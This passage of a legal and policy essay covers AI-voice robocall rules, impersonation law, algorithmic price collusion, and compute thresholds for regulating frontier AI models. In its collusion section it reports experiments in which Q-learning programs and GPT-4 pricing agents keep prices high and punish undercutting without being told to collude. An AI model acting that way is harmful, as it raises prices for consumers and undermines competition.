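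The defence has a slightly better argument about landlines, because the Act bans using an artificial voice on those calls "to deliver a message", and a company could say that a conversation is not a message. The cellphone provision doesn't contain those words. The argument is weak even for landlines if the agent is trying to sell something.

In January 2026, the Ninth Circuit ruled in *Howard v. Republican National Committee* on a text message with an attached video that played only if the recipient pressed it. The text counted as a call, but the court held that the Telephone Consumer Protection Act's restrictions on artificial or prerecorded voices cover only calls that begin with such a voice, according to Backman and Taub (2026) in *"You Had Me at Hello"–Not at Playback*. The court reasoned that Congress wanted to spare people from picking up the phone and hearing a machine.

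A federal court in Illinois had taken a similar approach three months earlier. The plaintiff had been talking to a live operator, and a recording played when the operator tried to transfer him. Burr & Forman's *Illinois District Court Holds Introduction of Prerecorded Message During Call* reports that the court held this did not violate the Act.

These decisions make sense for a stray recording. They fit less well when a person says hello and software conducts the next twenty minutes of the call, because the recipient then experiences nearly everything Congress objected to. A court could distinguish that case by treating the greeting as a formality, but the Ninth Circuit's wording doesn't make that easy.

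In August 2026 the conservative group Club for Growth asked the FCC to let political callers use recorded and AI voices on cellphones without consent. The group says these calls are not robocalls, because a human starts the dialling before an AI agent conducts the interview (Shepardson 2026, *Conservative anti-tax group seeks FCC approval for AI robocalls*). That may be a good answer to the restriction on automatic diallers, but it doesn't address the separate restriction on artificial voices, which is presumably why the group needs a waiver.

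Its president, David McIntosh, also wants political speech to be treated the way calls about package deliveries and bank accounts already are. He has a point, since it is odd to protect a delivery notice more than a campaign message. But when the Supreme Court found unequal treatment in 2020, it removed the exception instead of extending it.

FCC commissioner Anna Gomez and several consumer groups opposed the petition. Tim Harper of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital rights group, told the Associated Press that a waiver would weaken an important deterrent, although laws against deceiving voters would remain (*FCC considers allowing more political robocalls before midterms*, 2026). The petition was still pending on 20 October, according to The Dispute Index's *Political AI robocalls without consent* (2026). Token Runner's *Robocalls Before the Midterms* (2026) quotes an FCC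 spokesperson saying the agency had "zero plans" to act on it.

### A human caller with an altered voice

Software can turn a live speaker's voice into somebody else's before it reaches the listener. The FCC's reason for calling AI voices artificial doesn't clearly apply here, because a person is speaking. But the listener hears a synthetic voice, and the FCC's conclusion covers any voice that AI simulates.

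The FCC seems to take the wider view. Its *Implications of Artificial Intelligence Technologies on Protecting Consumers From Unwanted Robocalls* (August 2024) proposed exempting people with speech or hearing disabilities who use artificial voices to talk on the phone. They would hardly need an exemption if a human's choice of words were enough to keep a call outside the Act. The proposal would also have required callers to disclose at the start of each call that they were using AI.

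The narrower view fits the purpose of the Act better. A person with a disguised voice can make only one call at a time, so there is no flood of automated calls to prevent. Courts have already held that an ordinary live voice is not artificial, as a federal judge in New Jersey did in May 2026 (National Law Review, 2026). Disguising a voice is wrong only if it deceives, and the Act is a clumsy way to deal with deception.

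All these cases will get harder to prove. In a suit against an insurance marketing company, a judge let a claim proceed partly because the caller's voice had sounded "unnaturally perfect", according to Manatt's *Timing, Content and 'Unnatural' Voice Allegations Keep TCPA Suit Alive*. A person who receives a call from a good voice generator will not notice anything unnatural. The caller's records would show what made the voice, but a court normally won't order a company to hand them over until the plaintiff has a plausible claim.

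### The FTC's impersonation rule

Since April 2024, a Federal Trade Commission (FTC) rule has made it illegal to pose as a business, a government body or a government official, or to claim a false connection with one, if the lie is material and made in or affecting commerce. The rule applies equally to a cloned voice, a human mimic and a letter with a forged logo. The FTC can go to court for refunds and civil penalties.

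The rule does not cover people who pose as private individuals. In February 2024 the FTC proposed extending it to cover them, citing complaints about impersonation and the spread of AI. The gap matters for "grandparent" scams, in which a caller imitates a relative who urgently needs money. Wire fraud law already covers these scams, but prosecutors have to prove intent beyond a reasonable doubt, and a civil rule would be easier to use.

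The same proposal would make it illegal to supply goods or services to an impersonator while knowing, or having reason to know, that they will be used for impersonation. That could reach a company that sells voice-cloning software. It goes further than the British offence on image generators, which depends on what the tool was made to do. Makers of general voice tools could reasonably ask how much warning gives them "reason to know". The FTC had adopted neither change by mid-2025.

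The two sets of rules overlap less than one might expect:

| Call to a cellphone | Does the 1991 Act's voice rule require consent? | Does it break the FTC's rule? |
|---|---|---|
| AI agent that is honest about who it represents | Yes | No |
| Person says hello, then AI takes over | Probably not, under the recent rulings | Only if the caller poses as a business or official |
| Person speaking through voice-changing software | Unsettled | Only if the caller poses as a business or official |
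| Human impressionist posing as the recipient's bank | No | Yes |
| AI clone of a grandchild's voice asking for money | Yes | No, unless the FTC extends the rule to individuals |

The FTC's rule probably wouldn't have covered Kramer's call either. The call impersonated Biden, a government official, but the caller wasn't selling anything, so it would be hard to show that the lie affected commerce.

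## Price-fixing without an agreement

Under competition law, whether a price is legal depends on how it was set. Two American hotels may lawfully charge the same high price if each chose it alone, but their managers commit a crime if they agreed on it. In experiments, AI programs told only to make money have kept prices high without any agreement. California and New York both passed laws on pricing software in 2025. California's law still requires an agreement or coercion. New York's bans landlords from using certain software even without an agreement, but a federal judge blocked that ban in September 2026.

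### The agreement element

Section 1 of the Sherman Act of 1890 bans contracts, combinations and conspiracies in restraint of trade. Almost every contract restrains trade a little, so courts apply the ban only to unreasonable restraints. A claimant has to prove that separate parties made an agreement and that it harmed competition. If competitors agreed on prices, courts presume the harm, even if prices didn't rise. They judge most other agreements under the "rule of reason", by examining their effect on the market. People who fix prices face up to ten years in prison.

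An agreement need not be written or spoken, but merely copying a rival's price is not an agreement. Suppose two petrol stations face each other across a road. One raises its price, and the other follows because its owner knows that a price war would hurt them both. Drivers pay as much as if the owners had met in secret, but the owners have done nothing illegal. In *Bell Atlantic v. Twombly* (2007), the Supreme Court held that parallel behaviour alone is not enough to get a lawsuit past its first stage.

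Donald Turner, a Harvard law professor, defended this rule in 1962, arguing that no judge could sensibly order a firm to ignore its rivals' prices. Richard Posner, later a federal judge, replied in 1969 that firms which knowingly keep each other's prices high have in effect agreed. The courts have mostly followed Turner.

Prohibiting price coordination only when sellers had agreed to it did limited harm while coordinating without talking was hard. Rivals have to settle on a price, notice when somebody undercuts it, and retaliate. With more than a few sellers, this usually required talking, which left evidence. Agreement was therefore a fairly good proxy for coordinated prices. Software makes it a worse proxy, because a program can check a rival's price and respond within seconds.

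People who agree to fix prices are still liable if they use software to carry out the plan. In 2015 David Topkins, who sold posters on Amazon, pleaded guilty to price-fixing for agreeing with competitors to set their pricing programs to match.

### Programs that learn to charge more

Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*, reported the first widely cited evidence that programs can learn to coordinate by themselves. In the basic version of their simulated market, two sellers of competing products repeatedly chose from 15 possible prices. Each seller used Q-learning, a form of trial-and-error learning. The program kept updating its estimate of each price's long-run profit, given what both sellers had charged in the previous round. It usually picked the price with the highest estimate and occasionally tried another at random.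 The two programs could not send each other messages.

The researchers measured how much of a cartel's extra profit the programs captured:

profit gain = (actual profit − competitive profit) ÷ (monopoly profit − competitive profit)

The profit gain is zero under full competition and 100 per cent under a perfect cartel. The programs typically reached 70 to 90 per cent. With one group of settings, the gain was 85 per cent for two sellers, 64 for three and 56 for four.

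High prices alone would not prove collusion, because a program that had learned badly might also overcharge. So the researchers forced one program to cut its price. The other cut its own price in the next round, and then both gradually raised their prices back to the old level, which is how cartels punish a member that undercuts the others.

Learning took hundreds of thousands of rounds. At one price change an hour, 500,000 rounds would take 57 years. A firm could train its program in a simulation first, but the simulated rival might behave differently from the real one.

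Large language models avoid this problem because they are already trained when a seller starts using them. In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024) had GPT-4 set prices for both sellers in a similar market. They told it to maximise long-run profit and said nothing about cooperating with the competitor. Within a few hundred rounds, prices settled well above the competitive level. Prices were lower, but still above that level, when the instructions mentioned that undercutting a competitor usually increases sales. A business owner could write either version of the instructions without suspecting that the wording affected the chance of collusion.

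The models' written reasoning also included some concerns about price wars. When the researchers inserted such concerns into a model's reasoning, its prices rose. *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents* (2026) takes this as evidence that the written reasoning helps to explain the behaviour.

Later experiments suggest the effect is real but easy to disrupt. In *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (2026), language models that placed a high value on future profit raised prices by 22 per cent with two sellers and 36 per cent with three, but by only 11 per cent with four and 3 per cent with five. Three sellers also took much longer than two to coordinate. A language model and a Q-learning program failed to coordinate within 1,000 rounds, and prices stayed near the competitive level.

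How a market is set up matters as much as the number of sellers. *How language model agents reshape price competition* (2026) reports that some markets run entirely by language models came close to monopoly prices, while others settled at the competitive price. In the competitive markets, each model received a summary of past prices and could see what rivals charged. This is surprising, because members of a cartel usually need to watch each other's prices. Against simple programs that always undercut, the language models set a high price, which led the simple programs to raise theirs towards it.

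Sellers can also avoid competing by dividing up the market. *Institutional AI* (2026) describes a 2024 experiment in which language models selling several products came to specialise in different ones without communicating directly. If human competitors agreed to do that, courts would treat it as automatically illegal, like price-fixing.

These simulated markets leave out a good deal:

- They usually have two to five sellers, and no newcomer can enter and undercut them.
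- Each seller typically posts one price per round, without haggling, free months or year-long contracts.
- Sellers mostly run the same kind of software, and mixing kinds can prevent coordination.
- No manager overrules the program to win customers.

There is less evidence from real markets. Stephanie Assad and other economists studied German petrol stations after pricing software became widely available there in 2017. Where two stations competed, profit margins rose only if both appeared to have adopted the software. The economists had to infer adoption from sudden changes in how a station set its prices. The two stations may also have bought the same software, which would raise a separate and simpler legal problem.

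### RealPage

Most lawsuits so far concern rivals who share a pricing tool. A shared supplier can be the centre of an ordinary cartel, which lawyers call a hub-and-spoke conspiracy. Each competitor deals with the supplier, and the competitors also agree with one another. If they have no agreement with one another, there are only separate contracts with the supplier.

RealPage, a Texas company, sells software that recommends rents to landlords. The Justice Department sued it in August 2024 and, joined by ten states, added six large landlords in January 2025. The complaint, reproduced in the department's *United States of America et al. v. RealPage, Inc. et al* (2025), alleges that landlords sent RealPage confidential data every day, including the rents in signed leases and how many flats would soon be empty. The software used this data to advise their competitors. By its own estimate, RealPage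 had at least 80 per cent of the market for such software.

The complaint quotes an executive who said that landlords using the product would "likely move in unison versus against each other". A landlord called another RealPage product "classic price fixing". Landlords could reject a recommendation, but the government said the software made rejecting one slower than accepting it.

Besides alleging a secret deal among landlords, the government argued that each landlord's agreement to share data with RealPage was itself an illegal restraint of trade. That agreement is easy to prove because it is in the contract.

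In November 2025 RealPage agreed to a proposed settlement. Its main terms are:

- When the software recommends rents, it may not use competitors' nonpublic data, with limited exceptions.
- Nonpublic data used to train the software must be at least 12 months old and must not come from a current lease.
- Current models may not use such data to distinguish areas smaller than a state, and future models may not distinguish areas smaller than the whole country.
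- Landlords must be free to reject recommendations, and each must choose its own settings for accepting them automatically.
- Any limit on how far a rent can move must apply equally to increases and decreases.

The terms last seven years, with an outside monitor for the first three. RealPage agreed to follow them while the court decided whether to approve the settlement. Willow Bridge, one of the landlords, also settled in July 2026, according to Law360's *Willow Bridge Reaches DOJ Deal To End Price-Fixing Claims*.

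Renters sued RealPage and about 50 large apartment companies in late 2022 and early 2023. In December 2023 a federal judge in Tennessee let their case continue, partly because each landlord handed over confidential data knowing that its rivals would do the same. Strupp (2026), in *Realpage rent-pricing case wraps with nearly $360M to renters*, reports that the court approved the renters' settlements in October 2026. Five attorneys general can still seek fines, but not damages for their residents, according to Law360's *AG Fines, Not Damages Allowed After RealPage Renter Deals*. Because nearly all the defendants settled, no jury has decided whether the landlords agreed to fix rents.

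### *Gibson v. Cendyn*

Without shared confidential data, this kind of case is much weaker. In *Gibson v. Cendyn Group, LLC* (2025), the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for Nevada and eight other western states, considered a lawsuit by people who had rented hotel rooms on the Las Vegas Strip. The hotels had adopted GuestRev, a program that recommends room prices, one by one over about a decade. They didn't have to follow its recommendations, though its supplier, Cendyn, advertised that customers accepted 90 per cent of them.

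The guests first claimed that the hotels had agreed with each other to use GuestRev. A trial judge found too few facts to support this. On appeal, the guests dropped the claim and argued instead that Cendyn's separate contracts with the hotels had together raised prices. The court replied that after buying the software, each hotel was as free to undercut its rivals as before and had the same reasons to do so. Judge Carlos Bea compared GuestRev to a market research firm that several hotels might hire to learn what guests want.

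The comparison is not entirely convincing, because a research firm doesn't tell each of its clients what to charge. According to Arnold & Porter's *Antitrust Implications of Algorithmic Pricing* (2025), the Justice Department had argued that using a shared algorithm to set starting prices can break the law even if final prices differ. It also argued that rivals can form an agreement by each accepting a software company's invitation to act together.

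The ruling is narrow. The court noted that its analysis might change if Cendyn had shared one hotel's confidential data with others, which nobody alleged. Hotels that agreed among themselves to follow optional recommendations would still be breaking the law. The court also did not decide what happens when a firm hands all its pricing decisions to a third party, which would matter for a company that lets an outside AI agent set its prices.

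The Ninth Circuit panel's ruling protects rivals who buy the same pricing software separately and keep their data apart. Given these limits, the American Antitrust Institute's *AAI Asks En Banc Ninth Circuit to Reconsider Panel's Algorithmic Collusion Opinion* goes too far when it says the ruling would exempt shared pricing software from antitrust scrutiny. The Supreme Court declined to hear the case on 20 April 2026, according to Bloomberg Law's *High Court Turns Away Price-Fixing Case Against Vegas Hotels* (2026).

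### California's AB 325

California amended its own antitrust statute, the Cartwright Act, in October 2025. AB 325 took effect on 1 January 2026 and applies to every industry. It defines a "common pricing algorithm" as any method, including software, that two or more people use and that relies on competitor data to influence a price or other commercial term. It then bans two things:

1. using or distributing such an algorithm as part of a contract, trust or conspiracy to restrain trade
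2. using or distributing one while coercing somebody else to adopt the price or term it recommends, for the same or similar products or services in California.

The first ban adds little, since a conspiracy to restrain trade was already illegal. According to Mondaq's *California Passes Broad Limits on Common Pricing Algorithms* (2025), the law probably does little to extend the Cartwright Act in practice. The second ban is new but vague, and Morgan Lewis' *California Clarifies Antitrust Pleading Standard, Creates Uncertainty on Coercive Uses* (2025) describes the risk to companies. A supplier that cancels a customer's contract for ignoring its prices is probably coercing the customer, but it is unclear whether software that makes refusal tedious is coercive.

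The most useful change is in the California Legislature's *AB 325*, under which a complaint no longer has to include facts that tend to exclude the possibility that the companies acted independently. Renters or hotel guests could therefore get far enough into a case to obtain internal emails before having to prove an agreement, though they would still have to prove one in the end. Neither ban would cover two programs that learned to keep prices high without any human agreement, as in the Calvano experiment.

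### New York's rent law

New York went further, but only for housing. HSF Kramer's *New York's Prohibition on Algorithmic Rental Pricing Programs Goes Into Effect* (2025) describes section 340-b of the state's General Business Law, in force since 15 December 2025. A landlord or manager breaks it by:

- setting or adjusting rents or other lease terms
- on the recommendation of software that performs a "coordinating function"
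- knowingly or with reckless disregard.

Software performs a coordinating function if it collects information such as rents or lease dates from two or more landlords, processes it by computer and recommends terms. The data need not be confidential, and nobody has to show that landlords agreed or that rents rose. A separate provision still refers to an agreement. It bans helping landlords agree not to compete, for instance by licensing such software to them.

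RealPage sued in November 2025, arguing that the law violated its freedom of speech. On 29 September 2026 Judge Valerie Caproni temporarily blocked the ban on landlords' use of the recommendations. Devlin (2026) explains in *A Recent SDNY Decision Sets Up a First Amendment Test* that she treated the recommendations as commercial speech even though software generates them. A state can restrict commercial speech only if the restriction fits its purpose reasonably well, and she thought RealPage would probably show that this one did not. She called the decision a "close call".

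Antitrust law had avoided free speech problems because courts have long treated an agreement to fix prices as conduct rather than protected speech, even though people use words to make one. New York removed the requirement of an agreement, so the state was restricting a company's advice to its customers. Congress made a similar mistake in 1996, when it extended its ban on child abuse images to images made without a real child.

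The state asked the judge to reconsider, and RealPage opposed the request in late October, according to Law360's *RealPage Says NY Can't Get Redo For Blocked Software Law*. The injunction covers only part of the law.

Fourteen cities and counties have passed similar rules, according to Morgan Lewis' *Algorithmic Rent-Pricing Litigation Expands Under New State and Local Laws* (2026), and tenants began suing under several of them in July and August 2026. San Francisco's rule covers only software that uses competitors' nonpublic data. It allows penalties of up to $1,000 per violation, and each month in each flat can count as a separate violation. A 300-flat building could therefore owe up to $3.6 million for a year. RealPage sued Berkeley over its version but dropped the case in January 2026.

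| Law | Must there be an agreement? | What data does the rule concern? | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sherman Act, section 1 | Yes | None in particular, though sharing confidential data can be evidence | In force |
| California AB 325 | Yes, or coercion | Any competitor data | In force |
| New York section 340-b, landlords' use | No | Data from two or more landlords, confidential or not | Blocked while the case continues |
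| San Francisco ordinance | No | Competitors' nonpublic data | In force, with a tenant's lawsuit pending |

### Banning the tool or the price

A ban on the resulting price would cover every way of reaching it, including programs that learn to coordinate by themselves, but somebody would have to decide what the competitive price was. Calvano and colleagues could calculate it because they had written the formula for demand. Nobody has that formula for flats in Seattle, where rents might rise because of collusion or because a large employer moved in. Landlords could not know in advance whether they were breaking the law, and courts would have to set rents building by building, which is roughly what Turner objected to in 1962. If a government wants to limit rents whatever their cause, landlords would at least know the limit under rent control.

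A ban on the tool is much easier to obey and to enforce, since a landlord knows which software it uses and a tenant can find out in a lawsuit, but it may also forbid useful software. Fisher (2025), a lawyer at the American Antitrust Institute, summarises the claimed benefits, including evidence that pricing algorithms can lower rents faster in a downturn. In some theoretical models, better forecasts also tempt cartel members to cheat. These are reasons to allow landlords to use software, but they don't show that landlords need their rivals' confidential data.

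Restricting the data is therefore the better approach. San Francisco's ordinance and the RealPage settlement both restrict the use of competitors' nonpublic information but let landlords use software that relies on public prices. This fits the harm more closely than New York's approach and should be easier to defend as a restriction on speech, although no court has yet upheld it on that ground.

It would do nothing about the programs in the experiments, which saw only prices that any competitor could see. For such cases, the economist Joseph Harrington proposed in 2018 that the law ban pricing programs that punish rivals for cutting prices, and that investigators test programs for this behavior. The forced price cut in the Calvano experiment shows how such a test could work. Investigators would need to test a language model with the exact instructions its owner gave it, because small changes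 in wording alter its prices. They would also have to distinguish punishment from ordinary competition, since a shop that matches a rival's discount may only want to keep its customers.

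## Rules for AI models based on training compute

AI law also has a process-based rule. The European Union, California and New York decide which models need special attention largely by training compute, the amount of calculation used to train them. The EU's threshold is 10^25 operations, and both states use 10^26. Lawmakers chose compute as a proxy for what a model can do, but it has become less reliable because developers now get more ability from the same amount of training and can train a model on a stronger one's answers.

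### What the number measures

A floating-point operation is a single arithmetic step, such as multiplying two numbers that may have fractional parts. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) give two ways to estimate how many of them a training run takes. The first starts from the hardware:

training compute = number of chips × seconds of use × peak operations per second × share of peak speed achieved

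In one of its examples, the Commission lists the top speed of Nvidia's H100 chip as 989 trillion operations per second and assumes that the chip runs at half that speed. At that rate, 10,000 chips would reach 10^25 operations in about 23 days and 10^26 in nearly eight months.

Training compute appeals to lawmakers mainly because it can be estimated before a model exists to be tested. Developers have to reserve chips in advance, so they can estimate how much compute they will use before training starts. *A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* (2025) adds that models' abilities used to improve predictably with compute, and that only a few companies make the necessary chips. It also warns that developers do not always disclose their compute, or even track it.

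President Biden signed the forerunner of these rules, Executive Order 14110, in October 2023. It required developers to report to the federal government on models trained with more than 10^26 operations, or more than 10^23 if the training data was mainly biological sequences. President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025.

### The EU's presumption

The EU's AI Act puts extra duties on general-purpose models that pose "systemic risk", which it defines mainly as models whose capabilities match or exceed those of the most advanced ones. Because capabilities are hard to measure, the Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10^25 operations has reached that level. The consolidated text of July 2026, reproduced in the European Commission's *Article 51*, keeps this figure. Compute therefore serves as evidence of capability, which a provider can rebut, and is not part of the definition.

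The Commission counts nearly all the computing that adds to a model's abilities before release, including fine-tuning (further training after the main run) and generating private synthetic data. If a developer generates 100 samples and trains on the best ten, the computing for all 100 counts. The Commission does not count computing used for safety testing or failed experiments.

A provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that a model will cross the threshold, even if training has not finished. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, the provider must also test the model, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and keep the model secure. These duties began on 2 August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them for another year. *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026) reports that the Commission can now restrict access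 to a model and fine its provider up to 3 per cent of global turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Providers of models already on the market when the duties began have until August 2027 to comply.

When a provider notifies the Commission, it can argue that its model is not among the most advanced, but it must supply evidence, such as actual or forecast test scores. Its duties continue while the Commission decides. The provider can't use its safeguards as grounds for an exemption, because reducing the risk is one of those duties.

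### California and New York

California's first attempt, SB 1047, would have covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations at a cost above $100 million. It would also have covered models made by fine-tuning one of these with at least 3 × 10^25 operations, according to an analysis by the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024, objecting that a law aimed only at the largest and most expensive models could give the public a false sense of security.

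A year later he signed SB 53, which uses the same threshold but requires much less. The threshold counts compute from the original training run and from any later fine-tuning or other material modification (AGORA, *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025). Anyone who trains a model above it must publish a short report when they release the model, tell the state about critical safety incidents within 15 days, and not mislead the public about catastrophic risk, which is roughly the risk of a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes over $1 billion in damage.

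Developers that, together with their affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue the previous year must also publish and follow a plan for assessing and limiting catastrophic risk. The revenue test exempts small companies and universities from this requirement, but revenue is a poor measure of danger. A well-funded company with no sales yet could train the most capable model in the world and have only the lighter duties.

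New York's legislature passed a stricter bill, the RAISE Act, in 2025. The original version would have forbidden large developers to release a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, with fines of up to $10 million for a first violation (New York State Senate, *Responsible AI safety and education act*, 2025). Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December after agreeing on changes with legislators. She signed the amendments on 27 March 2026 (Davis Wright Tremaine, *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers*, 2026).

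The amended RAISE Act, the New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, closely follows California's law. It drops the ban on risky releases and cuts the maximum fine for a first violation to $1 million. It is stricter than California's law on incidents, which developers must report within 72 hours. Large developers must also file a disclosure statement every two years and share the cost of the office that supervises them. The original act defined a large developer as one that had spent over $100 million on computing for frontier models. The amendment replaced this with a revenue test, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*.

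| Rule | Threshold | Who has the heaviest duties | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| US Executive Order 14110 | 10^26, or 10^23 for mainly biological data | Every developer above the threshold | Revoked in January 2025 |
| EU AI Act | 10^25, which the provider can rebut | Providers of models above the threshold, or that the Commission designates | In force, with fines possible since August 2026 |
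| California SB 53 | 10^26 | Developers with over $500 million in revenue | In force since January 2026 |
| New York RAISE Act | 10^26 | Developers with over $500 million in revenue | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 |

### Why compute has become a weaker guide

Running a trained model is called inference. Many models now work through a problem at length before answering, and often do better when they use more computing. *A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* reports that inference uses about four times as much computing as training, and predicts that its share will grow. *Beyond Training* (2026) compares the laws that use compute thresholds and finds that none attaches any duty to inference. New York's original bill came closest, since it would have required large developers to test whether running a model with more computing increased the danger, but the amended text omits this.

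Training methods also improve, so the same number of operations produces a more capable model over time. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) cites the researcher Sara Hooker, who called fixed thresholds "shortsighted and likely to fail to mitigate risk".

Two models released in 2024 show how large the difference can be. The Commission's second formula estimates the compute of a typical language model from its size and its training text:

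training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

The largest version of Meta's Llama 3.1 had 405 billion parameters, the numbers a model adjusts as it learns, and trained on about 15.6 trillion tokens, which are short pieces of text. That works out to 3.8 × 10^25 operations. Five months later the Chinese company DeepSeek released V3, trained on 14.8 trillion tokens. V3 has 671 billion parameters but uses only 37 billion of them for each token, so its training works out to about 3.3 × 10^24 operations.

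V3 took less than a tenth of the compute of Llama 3.1, yet it scored higher on most of the tests that DeepSeek reported. Llama 3.1 is well above the EU's threshold, and V3 is at a third of it. DeepSeek then trained V3 further to make R1, a model that reasons before it answers. In 2025 DeepSeek put the cost of that step at $294,000, about 5 per cent of the $5.6 million it had reported for V3. Neither figure includes earlier research, so they understate what it cost to build the models, but the thresholds leave out most of that research too.

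### Distillation

In distillation, a developer trains a model on the outputs of a stronger one. Most of the computing that made those outputs good went into training the stronger model, and the EU guidelines expressly exclude it from the new model's total. The guidelines do count the computing used to generate private training data, but a company that collects answers from a rival's service can only guess how much computing the rival used to produce them.

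New York's original bill also covered any model distilled from one above the threshold if the computing for the distilled model cost more than $5 million. The final law omits this clause, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*. The clause would have had a limited effect, because the bill's duties fell only on developers that had spent over $100 million on covered models in total. A newcomer that distilled one model for $6 million would have had no duties, so the clause would mostly have covered smaller models from companies that the law already reached.

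Distillation has since become a diplomatic dispute. In September 2026, three American security agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of "industrial-scale" distillation of American models, The Next Web reported. In talks that July, Chinese officials had defended distillation as a standard technique, according to Reuters. Distillation is common and not in itself illegal, though the terms of OpenAI and Anthropic restrict using it to build competing models. An unnamed American official told Reuters that the US government sees it as the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap, while two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one factor among several.

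The American complaint about distillation is that companies take the benefit of other companies' work. Safety regulators have a separate problem, which would remain even if every developer had permission to distill. A distilled model may be nearly as capable as one trained with more than 10^26 operations, though its own training used far fewer, so California's and New York's laws would not cover it. Drug laws have a similar gap when a new precursor can replace a listed one and officials have not yet added it to the list.

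### Designation and modified models

Under European law, the European Commission can designate a model as posing systemic risk even if its training compute is below the threshold, provided its capabilities or impact match those of the most advanced models. The Commission can do this on its own initiative or after an alert from a panel of scientists. The criteria include test results, the size of the model and its training data, and how many people and businesses use it. *General-Purpose AI Model Reach as a Criterion for Systemic Risk* proposes a way to measure use, because harms such as bias grow with the number of people a model affects.

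Designation is a result-based rule, so it can reach a distilled model. But officials have to notice the model and then show what it can do, whereas a provider above the threshold has to report itself. *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) gives the size of the Commission's evaluation unit. *EU Commission sets out priorities for AI Act implementation* (Bertuzzi, 2026) cites an internal document, seen by Bertuzzi, which shows that the Commission gave low priority this year to further rules on the designation criteria. The Commission has done little to prepare for using its power to designate models.

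Models that another company has modified raise a similar problem. Under the Commission's guidelines, that company normally takes on a provider's duties only if its modification used more than a third of the original model's training compute. Fine-tuning typically uses less than 1 per cent of that compute, according to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*. If an outside company had turned V3 into R1, it would also have used far less than a third.

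The Commission acknowledges that few modifications meet the test today and describes it as forward-looking. The test protects the many businesses that adapt a model for customer service or translation, but it measures the computing power used to modify a model rather than the effect of the change. A study published by the JRC (2025), the Commission's research service, examines an alternative that would treat a modified model as new if its behaviour had changed enough.

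### Regulating by tested ability or by company

Developers already use capability thresholds. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) lists the policies of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, which require stronger safeguards once a model reaches specified capabilities. California and New York require large developers to define such thresholds and publish them. A law could go further and make every duty depend on a test result.

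Rules based on tests of what a model can do would fit the harm much better than rules based on training compute, but a test comes after training, when a dangerous model already exists and someone could steal it. The result also depends on how the tester runs the model. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) concludes that one score, measured under one set of conditions, cannot fully describe what a leading model can do. A regulator would have to specify how much computing each test may use. If developers ran the tests themselves, those that wanted to stay outside the law would have a reason not to test thoroughly.

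Dean Ball and Ketan Ramakrishnan argued in a 2025 paper for the Carnegie Endowment, an American think tank, that the law should regulate companies instead of models, with duties based on features of the developer, such as how much it spends on AI research. A company's internal work can be risky even if it never releases the model, and a spending threshold does not become outdated each time training becomes more efficient. The revenue tests in California and New York also consider the company, but they apply only to companies that have also crossed the compute threshold. A spending test would still not cover a small company that distils a powerful model cheaply.

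### A threshold for deciding whom to look at

Defenders of compute thresholds accept most of these criticisms but respond that thresholds are only a first filter. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) argues that a threshold flags training runs for assessment before they begin and burdens few companies, since few can afford runs that large. *Beyond Training* also supports using thresholds to identify models that may be highly capable, but argues that they cannot govern what happens after training.

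A compute threshold can be a tolerable rough proxy even if it covers too many models, because a false alarm imposes little burden, as with DNA screening. A company whose model is wrongly covered has to file documents and run tests, and in Europe it can ask to be excused.

Even so, the threshold needs to be kept up to date. *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (Bertuzzi, 2026) reported in April that tens of models would soon pass the EU's threshold. The experts drafting the EU's code of practice had assumed that only about 5 to 15 companies would face the heaviest duties, according to a statement on a website run by the Future of Life Institute. The Act requires the Commission to update the threshold when necessary, and *Collection of External Scientific Studies on General-Purpose AI Models* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025) recommended regular reviews. The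 Commission made a review one of its priorities for 2026, according to *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (LexisNexis, 2026).

California's Department of Technology must recommend by 1 January 2027, and every year after that, whether to change the state's definitions. The statute directs it to prefer definitions that a developer can apply before training and that outsiders can check. Both preferences favour definitions based on training compute over those based on tests of ability.

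The defence is much weaker against the complaint that a threshold covers too little. If a filter misses a dangerous model, nobody has a reason to examine it, so the mistake may go unnoticed until the model does harm. California's legislature acknowledged in SB 53 that models from smaller companies "may pose significant catastrophic risk" in future and that new legislation may then be needed. Raising the EU's figure would spare models that are no longer among the most advanced, but it would also leave more efficient and distilled models below the threshold. The Commission would then need to be readier to designate models one by one.
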